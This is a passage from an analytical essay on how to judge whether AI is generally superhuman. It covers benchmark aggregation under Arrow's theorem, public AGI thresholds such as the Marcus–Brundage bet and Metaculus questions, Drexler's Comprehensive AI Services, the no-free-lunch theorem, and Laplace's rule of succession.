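People can fill the gaps in a system's abilities, which Jones and Tonetti's model allows because either people or machines can do each task. If a person took over the two stages of the ten-stage job that the system does badly, the job would take 6.4 days, which is 1.56 times as fast as the best human working alone. So a system that is slower than the best human on its own can still be very valuable as a partner.

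But the person's two days of work remain, so the team can never be more than five times as fast as the human alone, however fast the machine becomes at its eight stages. Jones gives a similar example from research, where computers invert matrices (grids of numbers) very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert.

This reply is sound for predicting economic effects, but it doesn't show that the machine is superhuman overall, because the human and the machine produce the result together. If human help counted, a calculator used by a good mathematician would also qualify.

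The formula matters less if machines soon do every task well. Someone can accept that weak links limit output but expect them to disappear quickly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to different views of weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier.

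### Ranking systems across domains

Many tests avoid scores such as "three times as good" and only rank the systems in each domain. Combining the rankings raises a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in voting. In 1950 he proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to AI tests by treating each task as a voter and each system as a candidate. The conditions are:

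- **Universality:** the method works for any combination of task rankings.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if one system ranks above another in every task, it ranks above it overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two systems depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on any other system.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single task always decides the overall order.

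The result must also be a consistent ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. No method can satisfy all these requirements with three or more systems.

Majority voting fails the consistency requirement. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three older language models answering questions in formal logic. The voters are three measures of performance on this one subject.

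| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2nd | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3rd | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Each model loses to another on most measures, so none of the three is the best by majority rule.

A win rate avoids such circles because it counts how often each system beats each of its rivals across all the tasks, which always produces a ranking. But it breaks the independence condition, as Zhang and Hardt show by adding a fourth system to an example with nine tasks and three systems.

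| Number of tasks | Order with three systems | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B have ten wins each and C has seven. After D joins, B leads with 19 wins and A has 16 (the paper prints 17, an error that doesn't affect the order). The lead changes even though the order of A, B and C within each task is unchanged, because B beats D in all nine tasks and A beats D in only six.

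The same thing happens with real models. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on high-school world history by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. When they added Llama-2, it came last, but Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all the others, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's rank for speed but not GPT-3.5's.

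One way out of Arrow's theorem is to drop universality, because real tasks don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Suppose we can line up the models, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that each measure's ratings peak at one point on the line and fall on either side. With an odd number of measures, majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues looked for this and two other helpful patterns in a set of exams covering 57 subjects. Majority voting was consistent in 94% of nearly 200,000 comparisons, against 67% for random rankings. It was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

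Another option is to not require a complete ranking. Gordienko and colleagues tested majority voting on OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets, and it ranked the models consistently on 40 of them. On another 21, the ranking was circular in places, but one model still beat every other. On 18 of the remaining 19, they could identify only a shortlist of models that each beat every model outside it.

Testers can also use the scores themselves, which Arrow's theorem doesn't cover. They then need to make scores from different tasks comparable. Zhang and Hardt point out that a task with widely spread scores can dominate an average. If testers replace some correct answers in one exam's answer key with random ones, the models should still finish in the same order, but their scores will be closer together, so that exam will have less influence on the average.

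Zhang and Hardt measured how much such irrelevant changes could alter the model rankings in 18 tests, seven based on scores and eleven on rankings. The more the tasks in a test disagreed about which models were best, the more easily the overall ranking changed. This is a particular problem for tests of general ability, which need very different tasks.

But Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle to deciding whether a system is superhuman. The theorem applies only when there are at least three candidates, and comparing one system with one human standard involves only two. Majority voting between two candidates can tie, but it can't produce a cycle. The theorem applies again when we rank several AI systems together, or include the median adult, the best expert and a large research group in the same ranking.

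### Whether every overall score is arbitrary

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary. Calculating one requires a list of task types, a weight for each, and a formula for combining the results. They say that if one reasonable set of these choices rates a system at 3.56, another equally plausible set will always give a very different answer.

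Like Legg and Hutter, they treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in different environments, but they see no natural way to weigh all the possible goals and environments against each other. They conclude that generality varies by degree along many dimensions, with no sharp break between narrow and general systems. They don't think an IQ test can supply a scale, because its puzzles may not indicate wider abilities in machines even if they do in humans.

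The invented profile supports them, because it gives 1.87 or 0.69 depending on the formula. But suppose a system scores above 1 in all ten domains. Each of the three means increases whenever any score increases, so all three must be above the human's 1. The minimum is also above 1, and the share passed is ten in ten. Changing the weights doesn't alter this as long as none is negative. So although the exact score is still arbitrary, the system is ahead of the human on all of these measures.

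This answer has a limit, because a score for a whole domain is itself a kind of average. Stockfish misjudges a few chess positions, so if testers divided chess finely enough, it would no longer be ahead of people in every part. The verdict therefore depends on how testers divide the domains, though not on the formula or the weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that such a system is likely. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside weaknesses that few people share, because machines work so differently from brains. If they are right, we will usually have to judge systems that are better than humans in most domains and worse in a few.

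Even for those systems, the result is often less arbitrary than it seems. In the invented profile, the two weak domains have 20% of the total weight. The arithmetic mean would fall below 1 only if that share were more than 62%, and the geometric mean only if it were more than 31%. The harmonic mean would rise above 1 only if the share were less than about 10%. People who disagree about the result can ask how important those two domains are and how far strength elsewhere can compensate. For the ten-stage job, both questions have definite answers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest against a score meant for every purpose, and they accept that generality is always relative to the goals and environments that interest us.

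They also warn against making too much of a single strange mistake. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show. This is a good reason not to define a system's general intelligence by its lowest score, but failure at an entire domain should still count.

### Why no exact number marks the boundary

Suppose everyone agrees on a list of 100 equally important domains and counts how many a system passes. A system that passes all 100 is clearly superhuman overall, and one that passes only protein structure prediction clearly isn't. If 90 is enough, it is hard to see why 89 shouldn't be, since one domain in a hundred seems too small to make the difference. But the same reasoning leads from 89 to 88 and eventually to zero.

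Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because a heap of sand seems to remain a heap after losing a single grain. The usual lesson is that "heap" is vague, and "superhuman overall" and Bostrom's "virtually all" are vague in the same way. These words still have meaning, just as some men are plainly bald and others plainly are not, even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald.

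Under supervaluationism, one approach to vagueness, a statement is definitely true only if it is true under every reasonable way of making its words exact. If reasonable people would put the line for general superhuman capability anywhere from 80 domains to 98, a system that passes 99 definitely qualifies and one that passes 60 definitely doesn't. If a system passes 90, the statement that it qualifies is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Some philosophers believe there is an exact boundary but nobody can know where it is. Under either view, more testing wouldn't tell us whether 90 is enough.

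An exact cutoff would also be hard to apply. Suppose testers can't examine every domain, so they draw 100 at random from a much larger list. A system that is superhuman in 90% of the list will usually pass between 84 and 96 of the 100, so whether it meets a requirement of 90 would depend largely on luck.

People who need a yes-or-no answer about whether an AI has general superhuman capability still have to choose how many domains it must pass. Countries set a voting age in a similar way, although few people think that anyone becomes wise enough to vote on a particular birthday.

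### Thresholds that people have committed to

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, made a bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, including:

- following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh
- learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours
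- writing legal briefs without inventing cases
- writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

Brundage wins the bet if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. He and his opponent describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as at the limits of the most capable people. Eight passes must therefore include at least two of the hardest four. Ten completely separate systems would not count, although developers may adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

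If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident to expect a gain. But Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows that 54 forecasters gave him only a 17% chance in January 2025. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. The bet still has more than a year to run.

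Metaculus, a forecasting site, has two questions about the arrival of general AI. The easier one asks when a "weakly general" system will appear. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises its four conditions:

- passing a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation
- scoring at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires everyday knowledge
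- reaching the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* requires a single system, rather than a set of specialised ones, to meet all four criteria, so a system that fails one does not qualify. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

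The single-system rule matters in practice. Blockchain.News' *Metaculus Bet Update* (2026) reports business professor Ethan Mollick's claim that AI had met every condition except the Atari game by February 2026. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test and GPT-4 with passing the SAT. These are three different models, so his examples don't show that any one system passed all three tests, though a newer model might well do so. Agent57 had already beaten the standard human score on the Atari game, but it couldn't hold a conversation.

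The stricter question also requires a single system to meet all the criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, includes a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose the machine. In March 2026, forecasters expected such a system in September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki. By late July, the forecasts on Metaculus's own list of AGI questions were October 2032 for the stricter question and August 2028 for the easier one.

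OpenAI's charter sets a much less exact threshold. It requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify how to measure "most". If the invented system's two weak domains accounted for 60% of wages, it would pass eight of the ten domains and still fail a test weighted by wages. The definition also doesn't specify whether the humans are average workers or the best ones.

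The vagueness could have financial consequences, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has used the term AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that an October 2025 agreement let Microsoft keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also gained rights to later models through 2032. The panel makes it harder for OpenAI to decide alone whether it has reached AGI, but its members would still have to decide what "most" means.

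| Threshold | How much the system must pass | Is eight in ten enough? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus–Brundage bet | 8 of 10 tasks | yes | agreed panel of judges |
| Metaculus, easier question | all 4 conditions | no | question's author and two experts, if disputed |
| OpenAI's charter | "most" valuable work | only if the eight cover most of that work | expert panel, under the 2025 agreement |

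Meeting any of these thresholds would be evidence of generality, but none requires a system to beat the best humans in almost every domain. An average college-educated person could meet the easier Metaculus conditions, and a system could win the bet for Brundage without writing a good book or screenplay. The charter comes closest because it requires AI to outperform people, but a system could satisfy it and still be worse than people at nearly half of paid work.

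## Whether a collection of specialists counts as a general system

Marcus and Brundage's bet rules out ten completely separate systems, and both Metaculus questions require a single system. Neither rule specifies how closely the parts must be joined to count as one. Suppose developers built a superhuman specialist for every domain on an agreed list and put them behind one chat window. Users might not be able to tell the result from a single general system until they asked for something that wasn't on the list.

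### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that general AI could take the form of a growing pool of services rather than one all-purpose machine. He called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a task done for a client, such as translating a letter or designing an aircraft, and the client can be a person or another program. His argument runs roughly as follows:

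1. AI systems come from research and development, and what they do is perform tasks.
2. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
3. Developing AI consists of human tasks too, such as designing networks and testing them, so AI can gradually take over that work.
4. The pool of services can then include the service of developing new services.
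5. General intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so a pool with this service is generally intelligent even if no single program in it is.

In his slides from the same month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler concludes that the "C" in CAIS (comprehensive) fills the role of the "G" in AGI (general).

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise, which Drexler presents as a hypothesis, already assumes that AI can do everything people do. His argument can therefore show what form general superhuman capability might take, but not that AlphaFold and the weather models make it more likely. The argument also depends heavily on the service that develops new services, because without it the pool would contain only tools that have already been built.

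Drexler also describes how a request could find the right service. He pictures tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile covering the tasks it can do. Software represents the request and each service as lists of numbers, or vectors, and looks for a close match:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors a and b point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Alibaba used this general approach to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. A task that falls in a gap between tiles goes to a slower service that trains a new model for it. If that fails, the task goes to research systems that try out new network designs, training methods and data. Each fallback handles a wider range of tasks but needs more time, data and computing. Finding the nearest service is the easier part,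 since even the nearest one may be no good at the task.

His main evidence that such a pool could work is that companies already work this way. No single employee of a chemical company has to master organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but the company manages all four. He also cites a translation program that looks like one system from outside but contains thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of these experts, which developed their specialities during training without anyone assigning them.

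Critics have mostly disputed whether AI will develop this way, rather than whether such a pool would be general. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, agrees that AI services will become superhuman in many ways before any single superhuman AI exists. But he thinks Drexler underestimates how far the services may converge into something like one agent pursuing goals, and that the model may not fit the period when AI becomes truly dangerous. Drexler concedes that there is no sharp line between services and agents, and he expects people with access to advanced services to build agents unless someone prevents it. Ngo's objection matters a great deal for safety, but services that merged this way would be at least as general as they were separately.

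*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years later, objects that Drexler neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The post's author had pictured, from reading the report, developers training a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. One reply to the post goes further and says that the trend is towards one huge system acting as a unit, and that GPT-4 was already more unified than Drexler's writing would have led readers to expect.

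In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his review of the report, Drexler admits that language models diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but he maintains that his abstract model still fits quite well. This defence is fair, because he had always allowed for broad services as well as narrow ones, and a language model can be a very broad service. But it also makes the model hard to test, because the model would fit both a world with a million small programs and a world with one large program that does nearly everything.

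### A language model with two specialist tools

Wheat rust is a fungal disease whose spores travel on the wind. Suppose an agricultural agency finds a strain with a mutated protein and asks an AI system whether the usual fungicide will still work and which farms should spray next week. The system is a general language model that can call a protein structure predictor and a weather model.

| Step | Who or what does it | What could go wrong |
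|---|---|---|
| Set the problem | agency staff | they overlook a more dangerous strain |
| Choose the tools and prepare their inputs | language model | it enters the protein without the mutation |
| Predict how the fungicide fits the protein | protein predictor | the shape is wrong near the mutation |
| Forecast wind and rain | weather model | the forecast misses a storm |
| Check and interpret the results | language model, then a biologist | nobody notices that the predictor reported low confidence |
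| Work out where the disease will spread | no tool available | the language model guesses |

Suppose both tools are perfect, and the language model has a 95% chance of success at each of three steps: choosing the tools, preparing the inputs and interpreting the results. If the errors are independent, it completes all three only 86% of the time (0.95<sup>3</sup>), and better tools can't improve that figure.

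The last row of the table is harder. A weather forecast doesn't show which fields the spores will infect. The language model could use the most similar tool available, perhaps one that predicts how smoke drifts, or it could reason from general facts about fungi. It could also write a new disease model and test it against past outbreaks, or tell the agency that it can't answer. Choosing sensibly among these options takes a general ability that neither specialist has, and connecting a third specialist, such as the tokamak controller, wouldn't help.

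The collection is therefore about as general as whatever coordinates it. If the agency's staff choose the tools, check the results and handle what the tools can't do, most of the generality comes from the staff.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than trying to isolate the model at its centre. Developers often don't disclose how the parts work, the parts may be hard to separate, and people will use the system with its tools attached. The human brain has specialised parts too. On this view, the wheat system gets full credit for its protein predictions. Burnell and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when engineers connect it to better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test. If a system looks up historical events on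 the internet, the testers learn how well it searches but nothing about its memory.

Burnell and colleagues propose giving people the same tools as the AI, which seems fair but cancels most of the advantage the specialist programs bring. A biologist and a meteorologist using the same two programs would get the same structure and forecast as the AI system. It could beat them only by choosing, checking and combining better, or by working faster. The wheat system is superhuman at two steps when compared with people without tools, but to be superhuman compared with people who have them, it would have to outperform them on the other steps.

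Testers also have to decide what belongs to the system before they set the tasks, or its developers could connect a suitable tool after every failure. A tool the system builds during the test should count, because nobody else supplied it.

### The case for specialising

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that researchers should stop treating generality as the goal. The group includes Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner formerly at Meta. They say that even humans are specialists, equipped by evolution to survive in the physical world. People find it easy to walk and recognise objects but hard to play chess, and the reverse is true of computers. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that are not particularly difficult to write, so Goldfeder and colleagues consider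 him good at chess only by human standards.

Proponents of specialised AI argue from limited resources. Organisms that improve in one niche often do worse in others. A neural network that learns several tasks at once can suffer "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for the network's capacity and its performance drops. AlphaFold succeeded with a design and training data aimed at one problem, predicting protein structures. Proponents think it very unlikely that an AI asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would beat a specialist at either task.

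AlphaFold shows that focusing on one problem can work very well, but it doesn't show that specialists always outperform general systems. General language models found and proved the gluon formula. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a general system might match a specialist by developing specialised parts inside itself. Their argument is therefore about how to build a broadly superhuman system, and it doesn't rule one out.

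Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) has been proposed as an alternative goal. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. The proposed measure is how quickly it learns new tasks, because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited and testing them all would be impossible.

"Any task" is a stricter requirement than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", but SAI is easier to reach in one respect, because the system only has to be able to learn the tasks, not already be good at them. Testers who measure learning speed still have to decide which new tasks to set, how well the system must do them, and how to combine quick learning in one with slow learning in another. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined. A fixed collection of specialists could not be an SAI, however large, but Drexler's pool might be one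 if its service for developing new services worked fast enough.

### General and universal intelligence

LeCun had made a similar argument on a podcast in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that human intelligence only seems general to us but is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

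Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as acting well across all computable environments. Hassabis used "general" in a less demanding sense, to describe a system that could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He compared brains and large AI models to Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they haven't confused the two, because they think humans have neither. Even if a brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say people feel general because people can't perceive their own blind spots.

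A person with pencil and paper could in principle follow a chess program's instructions. But if the program examines a million positions a second and the person examines one a minute, the person will need nearly two years to do one second of the program's work. Hassabis is right about what people could compute in principle, but Goldfeder and colleagues are right that this makes little practical difference. An ordinary laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody considers it generally intelligent for that reason.

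Hassabis makes a better argument when he points out that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people adapt well only to the tasks they evolved for. Losing to computers at chess shows that people have limits, but they could still learn a game they didn't evolve to play.

The dispute matters less for deciding whether an AI is superhuman overall, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers only domains of interest. A system could meet it without being able to perform every computable task.

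### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They summarise it as showing that no general-purpose method of learning or optimisation works best for every problem, and infer that an AI good at everything computable is infeasible. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from.

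For methods that search for the best option, the theorem can be written as

Σ<sub>f</sub> P(d | f, m, a<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(d | f, m, a<sub>2</sub>)

Here a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are any two methods, f is a problem, and d is the series of results a method gets in m tries. The sum covers every possible problem and counts them all equally. The theorem also assumes that the options and results are finite and that neither method tries the same option twice.

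A similar result holds for learning from examples. Suppose a hidden rule labels each of eight objects "yes" or "no", so there are 256 possible rules. A learner sees the labels of six objects and has to predict the other two. Four rules fit those six labels, one for each way of labelling the last two objects. If all four are equally likely, every method of prediction gets one of the two labels right on average, the same as tossing a coin.

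The argument is weak because it assumes that all problems count equally, when most possible problems have no pattern to find. Among all sequences of 100 zeros and ones, fewer than one in a million can be produced by a program shorter than 80 bits. Real problems are much more orderly. Related proteins have similar shapes, and tomorrow's weather develops from today's under the same physical laws. A method that looks for such regularities can do well in both fields, and it does worse only on strange problems that nobody needs to solve.

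If the theorem applied, it would also rule out SAI, because no system learns better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this by considering only useful tasks, but people who want to build general AI can do the same.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This separate argument assumes that work on one task doesn't help with the others. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 units of training to learn separately, but 60 of those units go on skills that all ten need, such as reading. Ten specialists need 1,000 units, while one system that learns the common skills once needs 460. If the tasks have only five units in common, the single system needs 955, and negative transfer could easily cancel out the 45-unit reduction. Goldfeder and colleagues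 agree that learning tasks together can help when they share structure. The theorem doesn't establish how much real tasks share, so that has to be measured experimentally.

### Finished skills and the ability to learn new ones

SAI is closest to the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. His measure accounts for what was built into the system, how much experience it needed, and how difficult it was to generalise from that experience to the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues object only to his calling this intelligence "general" and to his use of humans as the benchmark.

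On Chollet's definition, no number of skills a system has already learned is enough to establish intelligence. Two systems might play the same 1,000 card games equally well. The first holds 1,000 separate programs, each of which needed ten million practice games. The second started with the same built-in knowledge and learned each game in 20 hands. When someone invents another game, the second system is ready after 20 hands, while the first needs ten million more practice games, and would need them even if it had already learned another thousand games.

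The opposing view is that capability counts regardless of how a system acquired it. Drexler separates learning from competence with the example of a brilliant scientist who loses the ability to form long-term memories but can still solve hard problems. We would still call her intelligent. Burnell and colleagues likewise judge a system by what it accomplishes, not by how it does so. A hurricane forecaster who needs an accurate track doesn't care how much training data the model used. Fast learning also isn't enough for superhuman capability, since a gifted child learns quickly but can't yet design a bridge.

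The opposing view is right for a fixed list of tasks, because a collection that beats the best people at everything on the list has that capability even if each specialist took years to build. But people keep finding new problems, so "virtually all domains of interest" is not a fixed list. People are also good at learning, which Burnell and colleagues include among their ten faculties. A collection that can't learn therefore has one serious gap from the start and gains another whenever somebody needs something new. To close those gaps, it would have to build the missing specialists itself and check that they work. In the wheat example, it would need a working model of how the disease spreads before the farmers have to spray.

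## What past successes say about the domains not yet reached

A collection of specialists can be generally superhuman only if developers can build a superhuman specialist for nearly every domain. Nobody knows whether they can, so people argue from the domains where AI has already won:

1. AI has surpassed the best people, or the best conventional methods, in many domains.
2. Those domains are representative of the rest.
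3. So AI will probably surpass people in the rest.

The argument is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if its premises are true. A pollster who questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters learns a lot about the millions she didn't ask. If she questions 1,000 people at a political party's rally, she learns much less, even if they all answer honestly.

AI has had many narrow successes. It leads in chess, in predicting the shapes of single protein chains and in several kinds of weather forecast. The number of domains depends on how people divide them up, and some other published wins disappear when the comparison is fair. But a sceptic could accept ten successes on a list of 50 domains and still deny that they make general superhuman capability plausible. The next question is therefore what ten successes would show about the other 40 domains if the ten were representative.

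### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how strongly an unbroken run of successes should make us expect another. Let θ be the unknown share of domains in which AI can surpass people, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before we have any evidence. After n successes and no failures, the high values become more likely, with a probability density of (n + 1)θ<sup>n</sup>. The chance that the next domain also falls is the average value of θ, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that all m remaining domains fall is the average of θ<sup>m</sup>:

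∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> θ<sup>m</sup> (n + 1)θ<sup>n</sup> dθ = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With ten successes, the chance that AI becomes superhuman in the next domain is 92%. But the chance that it does so in all 40 remaining domains is 11/51, or about 22%. Raising that chance to 90% would take 359 successes, with the same 40 domains still remaining.

Most definitions of superintelligence don't require AI to surpass people in every domain, and the probability is much higher without that requirement. If "virtually all" means nine in ten, Laplace's rule gives a 79% chance, under the same assumptions, that AI will surpass people in enough domains (at least 45 of the 50).

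Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts that Laplace counted 5,000 years of recorded history, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. By the same rule, the chance that it will rise every day for another 4,000 years is only 56%. Critics have ridiculed Laplace for this ever since, but he immediately added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise. His rule applies only to a person who knows nothing beyond the record of past repetitions. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, called its probabilities minimums that other knowledge could raise. For AI, other knowledge could also lower them, because we know something about how researchers picked the domains.

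### Why the rule's assumptions fail

The rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ as equally likely. For 50 domains, this gives the same probability to each total from 0 to 50 successes, so AI starts with only a 2% chance of surpassing people in all of them. Ten successes multiply that chance by eleven. Zabell points out that a hypothesis that people initially consider very improbable will naturally stay so until they have checked a large share of the cases.

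In 1932, the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane instead gave a starting probability of one half to a universal law, under which every case succeeds, and spread the other half evenly over the possible success rates, as Laplace had. Ten successes in a row are certain if the law holds and have a probability of 1/11 if it doesn't, so observing them multiplies the odds in favour of the law by eleven. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives a formula that works for any starting probability. The table applies it to the 50 domains.

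| Initial probability of a universal law | Chance that all 40 remaining domains fall, after ten successes |
|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 22% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% (Haldane) | 93% |

For AI, the law might be that a computer can do anything a brain can do, and do it better. Some people find that nearly obvious and others find it absurd. They can agree about all ten successes and still disagree about the other 40 domains, because their answers depend heavily on what they believed beforehand.

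The rule also assumes that the domains are interchangeable, as if they had been drawn at random. Zabell mentions a standard worry about this assumption: people who study the colour of ravens see only the ravens in their own neighbourhood. AI researchers have similarly worked on the domains within reach. If a climber attempts a country's 50 mountains from lowest to highest, ten successes and no failures are very little evidence about whether the climber can reach the highest peak.

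Another problem with counting "no failures" is that, unlike a draw from an urn, an attempt at a domain never has a final negative result. AI that trails people today might still overtake them later, as chess programs did after trailing the best players for about four decades. The record would therefore show only successes even if half of all domains were permanently out of reach. A fair count needs a deadline. For example, someone could list the domains that researchers had seriously attempted by 2016 and check what share of them AI led by 2026.

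### Methods that extend widely, or only to favourable domains

It is more useful to compare two explanations of the same successes. On the broad hypothesis, AI's methods extend to almost all domains. On the restricted hypothesis, they extend only to favourable ones, which have plentiful data or simulation, fast feedback and clear scoring. Each success changes the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × P(success | broad) / P(success | restricted)

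Suppose the broad hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%. Both hypotheses predict success in a favourable domain, so let its probability be 0.9 if the broad hypothesis is true and 0.85 if the restricted one is. For an unfavourable domain, let the probabilities be 0.6 and 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the broad hypothesis |
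|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 10% |
| ten favourable successes | (0.9 / 0.85)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.8 | 16% |
| two unfavourable successes | (0.6 / 0.1)<sup>2</sup> = 36 | 80% |
| all twelve | 64 | 88% |

Ten more successes like AlphaFold's would barely change our view of whether general superhuman capability is plausible, because we would expect them either way. It would take 63 successes in favourable domains to shift the odds as much as two in unfavourable ones.

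The 80% figure depends heavily on the probability of an unfavourable success if the restricted hypothesis is true. If that probability were 0.3 instead of 0.1, two such successes would raise the probability of the broad hypothesis to only 31%.

The calculation also treats the successes as independent. If all ten favourable wins came from one technique, so that the first made the other nine certain, they would count as one win and leave the probability at about 11%. Two unfavourable wins that depended on the same skill would raise it to 40% rather than 80%. Real successes, like the Atari games, are usually partly dependent on each other.

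### How researchers choose their problems

DeepMind looks for favourable domains. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, Hassabis lists three things the company wants in a problem: a search through an enormous number of combinations, enough data to learn from or a simulator that can produce more, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise, like the score in a game.

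Protein structure prediction met all three conditions. An average protein could in theory take about 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, and anyone could score a prediction against a known structure. Experimenters had determined about 150,000 structures over 30 to 40 years, which Hassabis says was "just about enough". He says fusion, weather, materials design and mathematics have the same characteristics.

DeepMind's successes are therefore a sample of the problems it thought it could solve. Choosing problems this way is sensible, but it makes ten successes weak evidence about a domain that has no data and no score. Hassabis also says a lot of problems fit his description. If he is right, AI could transform much of science even if the restricted hypothesis is true.

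People test AI in much the same kinds of domain. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* proposes that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It lists five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the check closely tracks the solution's real quality
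- solutions can be ranked from better to worse, not just marked right or wrong

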